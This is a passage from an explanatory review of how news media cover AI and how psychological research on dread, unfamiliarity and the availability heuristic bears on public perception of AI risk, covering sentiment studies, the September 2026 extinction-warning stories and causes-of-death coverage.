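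*Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, which analysed 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023, found more reserved sentiment in reports on regulation and security. Business news can also be negative when it concerns workers. According to Sanchis, 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI appeared in the context of layoffs, and 52% of that layoff coverage was negative, while 18% was positive.

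Coverage also differs between newspapers. Costs dominated in 50% of the articles in *The Washington Post* and 43% in *The New York Times*, but in only 27% of those in *The Wall Street Journal*, where benefits dominated in 58%. The *Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles because it published more about AI than the others. In the remaining 108 articles, costs dominated in 46% and benefits in 34%. The overall finding that American newspapers favoured AI therefore depends on the inclusion of the *Journal*, a business newspaper.

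National differences in coverage could help explain why Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) summarises a study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles about AI and politics, from six newspapers in rich countries and six in poorer ones. Coverage was very different in the two groups, and it was most hopeful about the technology in the poorer countries. Public opinion differs between rich and poorer countries in roughly the same way.

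The comparison fits less well among rich countries. Sanchis found that European media described the risks of AI as more severe than media in any other region did, while North American media strongly tended to present AI as a transformative opportunity. Yet Europeans mostly worry less than Americans, the opposite of what we would expect if tone explained national differences in worry.

Results also depend on the period studied, and the two most careful hand counts of general newspapers stop before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Vicsek and colleagues chose a year when the volume of AI coverage had dipped. Earlier research by Chuan and colleagues, which Zai and colleagues cite, had found that the negative share grew as coverage expanded. In coverage after the launch, some researchers found more emphasis on danger than before, though one preprint still found mostly positive coverage.

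Articles on AI and politics in Mota's twelve newspapers also grew more than sixfold in the two years after the launch, according to Freie Universität Berlin, and mainly covered disinformation, elections and regulation. American concern about AI jumped during the first eight months of that period. The timing suggests a link, but the newspaper figure spans two years and several countries, so it is too coarse to establish one.

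Researchers use "negative" to mean several different things. Vicsek and colleagues counted any difficulty, risk or problem as a "cost", even if the article presented it as only possible. By that definition, a calm article about how hospitals test their software for errors would contain a cost. The most common cost, found in 53% of their 208 articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to human existence.

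A high share of negative coverage is only weak evidence that readers are getting a frightening picture of AI. An article about a clumsy chatbot is unfavourable to AI, but it may leave a reader less afraid of it. Zai and colleagues also classed worries that a country was falling behind in AI as an unfavourable position, so someone who writes that Germany needs far more AI would count as a critic.

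### Which risks make the news

Whether coverage misleads people also depends on which risks it describes. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts articles by the risk they report instead of giving them a single score for tone. Its categories come from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. The paper uses them to compare coverage in richer and poorer countries, and in American outlets of different political leanings. Such a comparison can show, for example, whether two newspapers with the same share of negative stories warn readers about different risks.

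Sanchis reports that in early 2026, nearly a third of the objections to AI in CARMA's sample were broadly ethical, while 13% concerned job losses and 9% monopoly power. Military use and privacy each accounted for 8%, and bias, copyright and environmental damage for 3% or 4% each. AI beyond human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. The four most prominent stories about AI in those six months were its effect on productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between the United States and China.

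Some of this shift followed events. Coverage of military AI surged after war broke out between the United States and Iran, and other negative headlines concerned a clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If AI is being used in a war, accurate reporting will include more negative stories about AI and war. The rise in the share of negative coverage that CARMA found could therefore reflect worse events, a stronger preference among news outlets for covering bad ones, or both.

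### The charge of hype

Many critics of AI journalism make the opposite complaint, that reporters repeat the industry's promises. In a 2018 report on British news, Brennen and colleagues called the debate "industry-led", and later work has often found that business people are prominent among those quoted. In the Sanchis study, chief executives and other senior managers made up 55% of the leading commentators, compared with 14% for academics, 3% for charities and think tanks, and 1% for trade unions. The pattern is similar in the earlier newspapers that Zai and colleagues coded. Journalists themselves supplied most of the interpretations of AI in those papers. Of the other voices, about 36% came from business, 31% from science and 9% from politics.

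Articles that quote company sources tend to be more favorable. Vicsek and colleagues found 52 articles, a quarter of their sample, that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion. Benefits dominated in 71% of them. In the 41 articles that quoted no such person, benefits dominated in 12% and drawbacks in 71%. University researchers could also have a stake, since many described systems they were building.

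These figures don't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter who plans a critical story may look for critics from the start, and a reporter covering a product launch will call the company. Journalists can also add objections of their own, which is why 38% of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake still stressed costs. At *The Wall Street Journal*, the figure was 7%.

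Extravagant promises about AI are less common in newspapers than accusations of hype can imply. Vicsek and colleagues found them in only a small number of articles, usually in one or two sentences from someone in the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar result for *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. Journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT, but their reporting was more critical than accusations of hype suggest.

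Critics who say that AI coverage is too negative and critics who say that it is too credulous may be describing different kinds of coverage. The average tone reflects both Danish trade magazines and American reports on layoffs, but few people read an even mixture of the two. Both complaints can also apply to a single article, if it reports a frightening prediction made by people who sell AI.

### The extinction stories of September 2026

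On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that can improve itself and is far more capable than people. He thought their safety work was inadequate against the competitive pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake.

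The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, agreed in public. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for solving the problem in superintelligent systems.

Coxon's post drew 104 million views within about a day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a personal newsletter. Soon afterwards, in an interview published as CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared the development of AI to the film *Terminator*. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, a piece for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) accused ABC and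 NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" and considered the CBS evening programme fairer.

Other critics thought the coverage had helped the AI industry. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The socialist magazine *Jacobin* used the term "criti-hype", which the historian Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment, though he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. The French media critic Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, described a media panic that delighted the industry.

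The same interview could alarm a viewer and impress an investor, but there is little evidence for the effect Seymour claims such warnings have. AI companies have grown while their staff issued warnings, but they also released better products during those years. Showing that fear helps them would require some evidence that investors or customers respond to talk of extinction itself. If they do, software that classifies these stories as negative misses their promotional effect.

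Several critics also accused journalists of failing to check what they were told. Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press had falsely told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Any outlet that reported this as fact was wrong. But Coxon's post made a different allegation, about what the companies were racing to build, and a journalist who quoted it was reporting a real accusation by someone who had done that work.

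*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, objects that journalists repeated percentages and seldom asked for the evidence behind them. Stanciuc pointed out that Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate, and a bare number gives readers no way to judge whether it should be 1% or 50%. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), in *The Irish Times*, found that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Some reporters did look for other views. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) interviewed security specialists who thought that recorded incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

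It is easy to establish that the September stories were negative and hard to establish that they misled anyone. Coxon and Hubinger do hold these fears, so a report that they hold them is accurate. Two people cannot show how common the fears are among researchers, and a viewer who heard only from them might overestimate the agreement. Whether the stories exaggerated the danger itself depends on how large it is, which is exactly what the two sides dispute. No tally of past extinctions exists to compare with the headlines, as it might for plane crashes. (Several critics add that such stories distract from present harms, a claim that experiments can test.)

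All the counts in the table end by June 2026, so none of them includes this wave. Even an annual count that included it might change very little. Suppose news outlets publish 1,000 articles about AI in an ordinary month and 28% are negative, as in CARMA's latest figures. If a wave adds 500 negative stories in one month, the negative share rises to 52% that month (780 of 1,500) but only to 31% over the whole year (3,860 of 12,500). An annual average can therefore stay mildly positive even when most stories about AI in one month are negative, and someone who rarely follows the subject may see only that month's coverage.

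## Dread, unfamiliarity and the perceived risk of AI

A report that a military AI system chose the wrong target is far more alarming than a report that a bank's chatbot gave customers the wrong opening hours. The argument's third premise is that dread and unfamiliarity give such stories extra weight, as does a separate mechanism, ease of recall. Psychologists have measured dread and unfamiliarity since the 1970s, and several research teams have applied their methods to AI.

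### How psychologists map perceived risk

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, cars and X-rays. Participants judged how risky and beneficial each was. They also rated each on nine seven-point scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it and how likely it is to kill.

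The researchers averaged everyone's answers, so that each hazard had one score per scale. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for scales that rise and fall together and replaces each group of them with a single score. These invented averages for four hazards show the idea:

| Hazard | Uncontrollable | Fatal | New | Hard to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
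| X-rays | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Cars | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Bicycles | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns rise and fall together, and so do the last two, but you can tell much less about whether a hazard is fatal from whether it is new. Two scores per hazard therefore hold most of the information in the four columns. Averaging each pair gives nuclear power scores of 6.5 and 6, and X-rays scores of 2 and 5.5. Real factor analysis works on the same principle but gives some scales more weight than others.

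*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) described a larger version of the study, with 81 hazards and 18 scales, and named the two dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covers how catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable a hazard seems. Unknown risk is higher for hazards that seem new, unobservable or poorly understood, or whose harm seems delayed. Nuclear power scored high on both. X-rays scored low on dread but fairly high on unknown risk, since nobody can see radiation and any harm comes years later. Cars were familiar and fell near the middle for dread, although they kill far more people every year than nuclear power does.

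Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity in how risky people judged a hazard to be. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier it seemed and the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the number of deaths per year much more closely. Yet when Slovic's research group gave the nine scales to experts, students and members of two civic clubs, all four groups gave similar average ratings. The experts agreed that nuclear power was dreadful and unfamiliar, but they did not count this as part of its risk.

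### Accidents as signals

Slovic also used the two dimensions to explain why some small accidents have enormous consequences. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power around the world. A train crash that kills dozens of people may have little effect beyond the victims' families. People think they understand trains, so they learn nothing new from a crash. But they see an accident with an unfamiliar technology as a sign that worse may follow.

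In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) built a broader theory around this idea to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that technical experts consider minor. In their account, news organisations are among the groups that receive and pass on signals about a hazard, and they can weaken public concern as well as strengthen it.

It can be quite reasonable to treat an AI accident as a signal. If a human driver runs over a pedestrian, we learn something about that driver. If a self-driving car does so, the same software may be running in thousands of other cars. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the software has a serious flaw. Flawed software would cause a bad crash in half of all months, and sound software in 5% of them. After hearing of a crash in the first month, she should put the chance of a flaw at

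(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 53%.

She was right to raise her estimate from 10% to 53% after one crash, but a month without a crash is evidence too. If she had followed the cars through six months without a crash before hearing of this one, her estimate would be only about 2%. Newspapers report crashes but rarely report the months without them, so someone who learns about self-driving cars from the news could end up with an estimate much closer to 53% than to 2%. Readers could in principle infer from a lack of stories that there had been no crashes, but few people notice when stories are missing.

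This is the most plausible way for unfamiliarity to give bad news about AI extra weight. It requires only that people start out unsure about the technology and hear more about its failures than about the times it works normally. The example shows how this could happen, but not how often readers reason this way.

### Where AI falls

The largest collection of ratings includes AI but provides little information about it. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) assembled the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to nuclear energy. About 1,500 people rated how risky or safe the sources were, and another 2,360 rated them on nine scales like those used in 1978. Average ratings on the nine scales accounted for 82% of the variation in perceived risk across the sources.

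The old method performed impressively, but dread and unfamiliarity separated less clearly across a thousand hazards than they had across thirty. One dimension, resembling dread, dominated. The second explained hardly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match unknown risk. Ratings of how new or unknown a hazard was correlated with the dread dimension at least as strongly as with the second.

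Hussain and colleagues do not report AI's scores in the article. The scores would be dated anyway, because they finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out.

A more recent Italian survey does report a position for AI. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 300 workers in April 2025, just over half of them in information technology (IT). Participants rated seven digital hazards for overall risk and on nine further scales, five for dread and four for unknown risk. All the scores run from 1 to 7:

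| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and bank details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard. Carbone and colleagues also grouped participants with similar answers into four clusters, and AI had the highest unknown score in every cluster, including one in which 78% worked in IT. AI's dread score was in the middle of the seven hazards, only a little above the midpoint of the scale.

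Yet participants considered AI the second least risky item on the list. If unfamiliarity alone made a technology seem dangerous, AI should have been near the top. Across individuals, perceived risk was also practically unrelated to unknown risk, with a correlation of −0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants who found AI more dreadful did tend to find it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47.

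The comparison isn't entirely fair to AI's critics, because phishing and identity theft are crimes, harmful by definition, while participants read a description of generative AI as a tool that makes text, images and video, with ChatGPT as one example. People who work with computers may also worry less about such tools than other Italians do. But the result agrees with Slovic's finding that dread matters more than unfamiliarity.

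American polls are also some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity drives worry about AI. Concern has risen most among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots. But people can be familiar with a chatbot without knowing how it works or what its successors will do, and in that sense AI is unknown even to its developers. None of these surveys varied the news that people saw, so they can show that dread and perceived risk go together, but not that dread of a technology makes negative news about it more persuasive.

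### One technology, many uses

The term "AI" covers both software that reads medical scans and software that picks targets in a war. People have no reason to dread the two equally, so it makes little sense to look for a single position for AI. Questionnaire designers have begun to take this into account. Discourse Data 4 Policy's *Threats of AI Scale* describes a set of questions that researchers tested on three areas of application, because the threats people perceive may depend on what the system does. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asks about twelve named risks and then ten concrete uses, on the grounds that people judge a concrete case differently from an abstract description.

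The most detailed comparison comes from Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. After removing careless or incomplete responses, the researchers had data from 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. They had found the experts, most of whom worked in Germany, through professional contacts and published email addresses.

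The scores run from −100 to +100. A positive risk score means that people found the development risky, and "value" is their overall verdict:

| In ten years, AI... | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Benefit: public | Benefit: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps me with my tasks | 2 | −35 | 29 | 76 | 18 | 60 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 5 | 32 | 54 | 16 | 61 |
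| drives cars independently | 36 | −11 | 22 | 55 | 4 | 50 |
| administers justice | 65 | 40 | −26 | 22 | −43 | −12 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 72 | −23 | 1 | −51 | −45 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 35 | 19 | −5 | 15 | −20 | −4 |

Risk ratings depended more on what AI was used for than on who was rating it. The public rated AI in warfare 45 points riskier than AI in medical diagnosis, but their average risk rating was only 15 points above the experts'. Experts rated warfare as slightly riskier than the public did. The largest gap between the two groups' risk ratings in the table is 47 points, for self-driving cars.

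Some of the public's answers are hard to take literally. The statement that AI "destroys humanity" received a risk score of 42, well below the 61 for AI that "knows everything about me". Its average benefit score was −29, far above −100, though hardly anyone can think the end of humanity useful. Some respondents may have rejected the premise as absurd, and others probably answered in a hurry. Half of the public respondents finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, even if they spent no time on the other questions. Brauner and colleagues interpret the wider spread of the experts' scores as a sign of more nuanced judgement, but hasty answers would also narrow the spread of the public's scores by pulling their averages towards the middle.

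### How people weigh risk against benefit

Two people who agree about AI's risks and benefits can still reach different overall verdicts if one gives more weight to risk. Brauner and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly ratings of risk and benefit each predicted a person's overall verdict. Among the public, the weight was 0.361 for risk and 0.703 for benefit, so risk counted about half as much as benefit. Among experts, the weights were 0.195 and 0.623, so risk counted about a third as much as benefit.

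Suppose a member of the public and an expert both rate AI at 40 for risk and 40 for benefit. If the member of the public weighs risk half as much as benefit, their overall score for AI is 40 − 20 = 20. If the expert weighs risk a third as much as benefit, their score is about 27. The member of the public scores AI lower because they give risk more weight, even though both people rate its risk and benefit the same.

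That simple version leaves out the baseline in each equation, which is the verdict of someone who sees neither risk nor benefit. It was −10.1 for experts and −3.6 for the public. With the baselines and the full weights, the result changes:

Public: −3.6 − (0.361 × 40) + (0.703 × 40) = 10.1

Experts: −10.1 − (0.195 × 40) + (0.623 × 40) = 7.0

So the member of the public is now slightly more favourable to AI than the expert. The public put more weight on risk, but this doesn't explain its harsher overall view of AI.

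The verdicts differ because the public rated AI's risks and benefits differently in the first place. If we put the experts' average risk and benefit scores into the public's equation, the public's verdict rises from about −20 to about 0. The higher benefit score accounts for roughly 14 of those 20 points, and the lower risk score for only 6. By this calculation, Germans liked AI less than the experts did mainly because they expected less good from it, and only secondarily because they saw more danger. This weakens an explanation based on dread, although the equations describe how ratings go together and cannot show what would happen if someone's view of the benefits changed.

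Differences in how people weigh risk and benefit do not explain national differences very well either. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares responses to the same statements from 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese participants gave risk almost as much weight as benefit (0.463 against 0.484), while the Germans gave it less than half as much (0.337 against 0.715), but the Chinese participants were more optimistic. The exact weights are unreliable because the samples were small and made up of people who were easy to reach, but people can clearly take risk seriously and still be hopeful about AI.

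### How bad news about risk can lower perceived benefit

News about danger might cause some of the public's doubts about AI's benefits. In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that the riskier people thought a technology was, the less beneficial they tended to think it, and that this pattern depended on how much they liked or disliked the technology. If anything, we would expect the riskier technologies in use to be more beneficial, because societies tend to put up with a very risky technology only if it is very useful.

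The usual explanation is that people judge risks and benefits by a general feeling. Someone who has a bad feeling about nuclear power will rate its risks high and its benefits low without working out either. If this is right, a news story about risk can worsen the feeling and so lower the perceived benefit, even though the story contains no evidence about benefits.

Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving people information about only one side of a technology. Participants who read that its benefits were high, for example, tended to lower their estimate of its risk. In another experiment, the link between people's judgements of risk and benefit grew stronger when they had to answer quickly. Efendić and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2021 and again found that information about one side changed judgements of the other. The two information experiments are much better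 evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled what people read.

However, the 1978 study found little systematic relationship between the perceived risks and benefits of its 30 activities and technologies. For AI, the evidence so far is correlational. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found that people's ratings of AI's social risk and its social value were negatively related. In the German survey, members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The link was weaker among experts, at −0.30. Experts may be better at judging risk and benefit separately, but hurried answers by the public could also explain part of the difference.

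The German weights suggest how much the link could matter. Suppose a frightening story raises a reader's rating of AI's risk by 10 points. That alone would lower the reader's overall verdict by 3.6 points. If the story also lowers the perceived benefit by 5 points, the verdict falls by another 3.5, which nearly doubles the total effect. The 5-point figure is hypothetical, since nobody in these surveys read a story, but in this example a researcher who asked only about risk would miss nearly half of the effect.

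Some stories are evidence about both risk and benefit. If a hospital's AI system misses tumours, it is more dangerous and less useful than doctors thought, so a patient who changes both ratings is reasoning well. People make a mistake when they carry the feeling over to something the story had no bearing on, for instance by concluding from a report about AI weapons that AI must be bad at reading scans. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the same German respondents without the experts, also found a strong inverse link between perceived risk and benefit across the 71 statements. Respondents rated AI in warfare as riskier and less beneficial than AI in diagnosis. That may be correct, so we cannot tell from comparisons between uses how often people make the mistake.

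### What the averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that much of the psychometric model's success comes from averaging. When researchers average hundreds of ratings for each hazard, individual differences cancel out, and dread and unfamiliarity seem to explain nearly all the variation in perceived risk. Sjöberg found that they explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings.

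Recent data support Sjöberg. The averages in the Basel Risk Norms accounted for 82% of the differences in perceived risk between hazards. In the Italian survey, which compared individuals, dread accounted for 22% of the differences in the perceived risk of AI (the correlation of 0.47, squared) and for 7% to 19% of the differences for the other six hazards. The psychometric model is good at explaining why people in general fear malware more than bicycles. That doesn't show that dread explains why some Americans are worried about AI and others are not, which is a difference between individuals.

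Averaging also affects the comparison between experts and the public. When Brauner and colleagues compared people, risk had almost twice as much weight for the public as for experts. When they instead averaged the ratings of each statement and compared statements, the weights were nearly identical, at 0.504 for the public and 0.483 for experts. Their conclusion that experts discount risk therefore depends on the choice of analysis.

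Another way to avoid a misleading average is to look for groups of people who give similar answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) does this with a national sample of American adults from Pew's panel, and examines whether those who feel threatened by AI also worry more about road safety. The hypothesis is that people who find one technology threatening tend to feel the same way about others. To the extent that they do, some of what pollsters record as fear of AI is a more general apprehension that coverage of AI did not create.

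Even the two dimensions may change with the subject. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine standard scales to American opinion on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality always grouped together, as did ratings of how unknown the subject was to the public and to scientists. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension.

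Many complaints about AI concern control. A job applicant whose CV goes through an AI system cannot refuse it and may never learn how it works, but nobody expects the system to be deadly. The Italian survey's dread score averaged ratings of control, voluntariness, fatality and terror, so AI's middling score could reflect a strong feeling of powerlessness and very little fear of death. Readers who feel powerless may respond to different stories from readers who fear catastrophe, and a single dread score does not distinguish the two groups.

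## How memorable cases distort estimates of frequency

Most people who are asked how often AI systems cause serious accidents don't know the statistics, so they try to think of examples. If several come to mind quickly, accidents seem common. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. The argument's third premise includes this effect of memory, which could distort people's estimates even if they felt no dread.

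In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman introduced the term "availability heuristic" for judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The method usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings named 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others named 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. When 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

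There are two possible explanations for this mistake. The famous names may have come to mind more easily, or the listeners may simply have remembered more of them and judged by the number. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by making people recall so many examples that it became difficult. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 on which they had behaved unassertively. Most people can easily think of eight or nine such occasions but struggle to get past ten. The women then rated their own assertiveness, with these average results on a scale from 1 to 10:

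| Examples requested | After recalling assertive behaviour | After recalling unassertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The women who described 12 assertive acts had twice as much evidence of their assertiveness as those who described 6, but they rated themselves lower. They seem to have reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, they couldn't be very assertive. The result was only marginally significant, but Schwarz and colleagues found the same pattern with 158 students. They also found no sign that people who had to find 12 examples gave weaker ones.

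In a third experiment, some participants could blame distracting music for their difficulty recalling examples. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) report that these participants rated themselves as more assertive after recalling 12 examples than after recalling 6. Once they had another explanation for the difficulty, they based their ratings on the number of examples.

If people judge news events in the same way, one accident that comes to mind instantly could affect their estimates more than a long list they struggle to remember. Someone who immediately thinks of a driverless car hitting a pedestrian might conclude that this happens often. If a pollster asked for ten such accidents, the same person might get stuck after three and decide that they are rare. But these experiments were about people's own behaviour, which they know far better than the safety record of driverless cars.

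### Causes of death

The best-known evidence that news distorts estimates of frequency comes from research on causes of death, where official statistics provide the right answers. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, told students that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of their average estimates (geometric means, which a few enormous guesses cannot distort much):

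| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This may have nothing to do with the news, since people who are unsure of a number tend to avoid extreme answers. But the students also gave some causes much higher estimates than others that killed about as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the causes with unusually high estimates were mostly dramatic ones, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, while diabetes and other less dramatic diseases had unusually low ones.

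The students' average guess for homicide deaths was less than half the true number. Homicide is a standard example of an overestimated risk, but the students overestimated it only relative to other causes of death that were about as common.

The researchers went through 184 days of the local paper in Eugene, Oregon, to see whether newspapers had the same bias. The paper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide killed more people, and it reported no deaths from diabetes.

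The students' errors were much smaller than the newspaper's. There were 0.77 homicides for every suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6, and the students' estimates imply 1.26. The students wrongly ranked homicide as more common than suicide, as the newspaper's coverage did, but they did not simply copy its proportions.

People were also far too sure of these judgements. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up in which 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to another group how publicity and memorable cases were likely to affect their judgements and told them to avoid being misled, but the group's answers were no better.

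In 1979 Combs and Slovic extended the newspaper research to two newspapers on opposite U.S. coasts. According to Slovic and colleagues, diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The number of deaths the newspapers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates. Part of this correlation could have arisen because both reflected the true number of deaths. But when the researchers held the true number constant, the correlations were higher, at 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other.

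American news still has this bias. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death with articles published in 2023 by *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets divided their coverage very similarly despite their different politics. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news*, which includes 14 risks from 1999 to 2020, also found far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illness.

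In the 2023 comparison, terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. The ratio is so large partly because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year. It would also be inflated if the articles included attacks in other countries, since the death count did not. Our World in Data doesn't think coverage should match deaths exactly, because a newspaper that wrote constantly about kidney failure would not stay in business.

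### Whether the news caused the errors

These correlations cannot show that newspapers caused the errors. Editors may print what their readers already find important, as Slovic and colleagues acknowledge. Or drama may explain both the coverage and the estimates. A tornado makes front-page news, but someone who saw it would remember it without reading about it. The correlations also compare causes of death, not people, so they don't show whether heavy newspaper readers made worse estimates than people who read no newspapers.

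In a 2024 survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The news may not have caused all of this difference, because frightened people may look for crime news, and people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to follow it and to worry.

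A more serious problem is that the 1978 result may not hold up. In *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), the psychologist Thorsten Pachur searched for studies that had used at least half of the original causes of death and had measured both estimates and media coverage. He found only two, one from Germany with 45 participants and one from Switzerland with 85. He then sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic and tested these two datasets and the original in the same way.

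The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them relative to undramatic deaths only in the original American data. When Pachur combined the three datasets, the evidence was about seven to one in favour of no difference in how biased people's estimates were for dramatic and undramatic causes. Most of the other datasets he found, which had estimates but no measure of coverage, also showed no such difference.

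Apart from the true figures, the best predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. This suggests that people rely on examples that come to mind but discount the ones they know only from the media.

The two European studies were small, and Pachur compared only how people ranked the causes, so he could have missed errors that left the order unchanged. He also accepts that news might affect how worried people are. But his results undermine the simplest version of the availability argument, in which people count the stories they remember without considering where those stories came from.

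AI might be different because most people have little personal experience of its harms. Someone estimating deaths from heart disease can think of an uncle or a neighbour who died of it. Few people know anyone who has been injured by a driverless car, so they may rely on the news instead. They could also conclude that such injuries are rare because nobody they know has had one. We can't tell from the research on causes of death which of these people do.

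### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test case because we can count crashes and miles, which we cannot do for most harms from AI. Suppose human drivers and driverless cars have the following records in one year:

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Injury crashes | 10,000 | 50 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 1 | 0.5 |
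| Share of crashes in national news | 1% | 80% |
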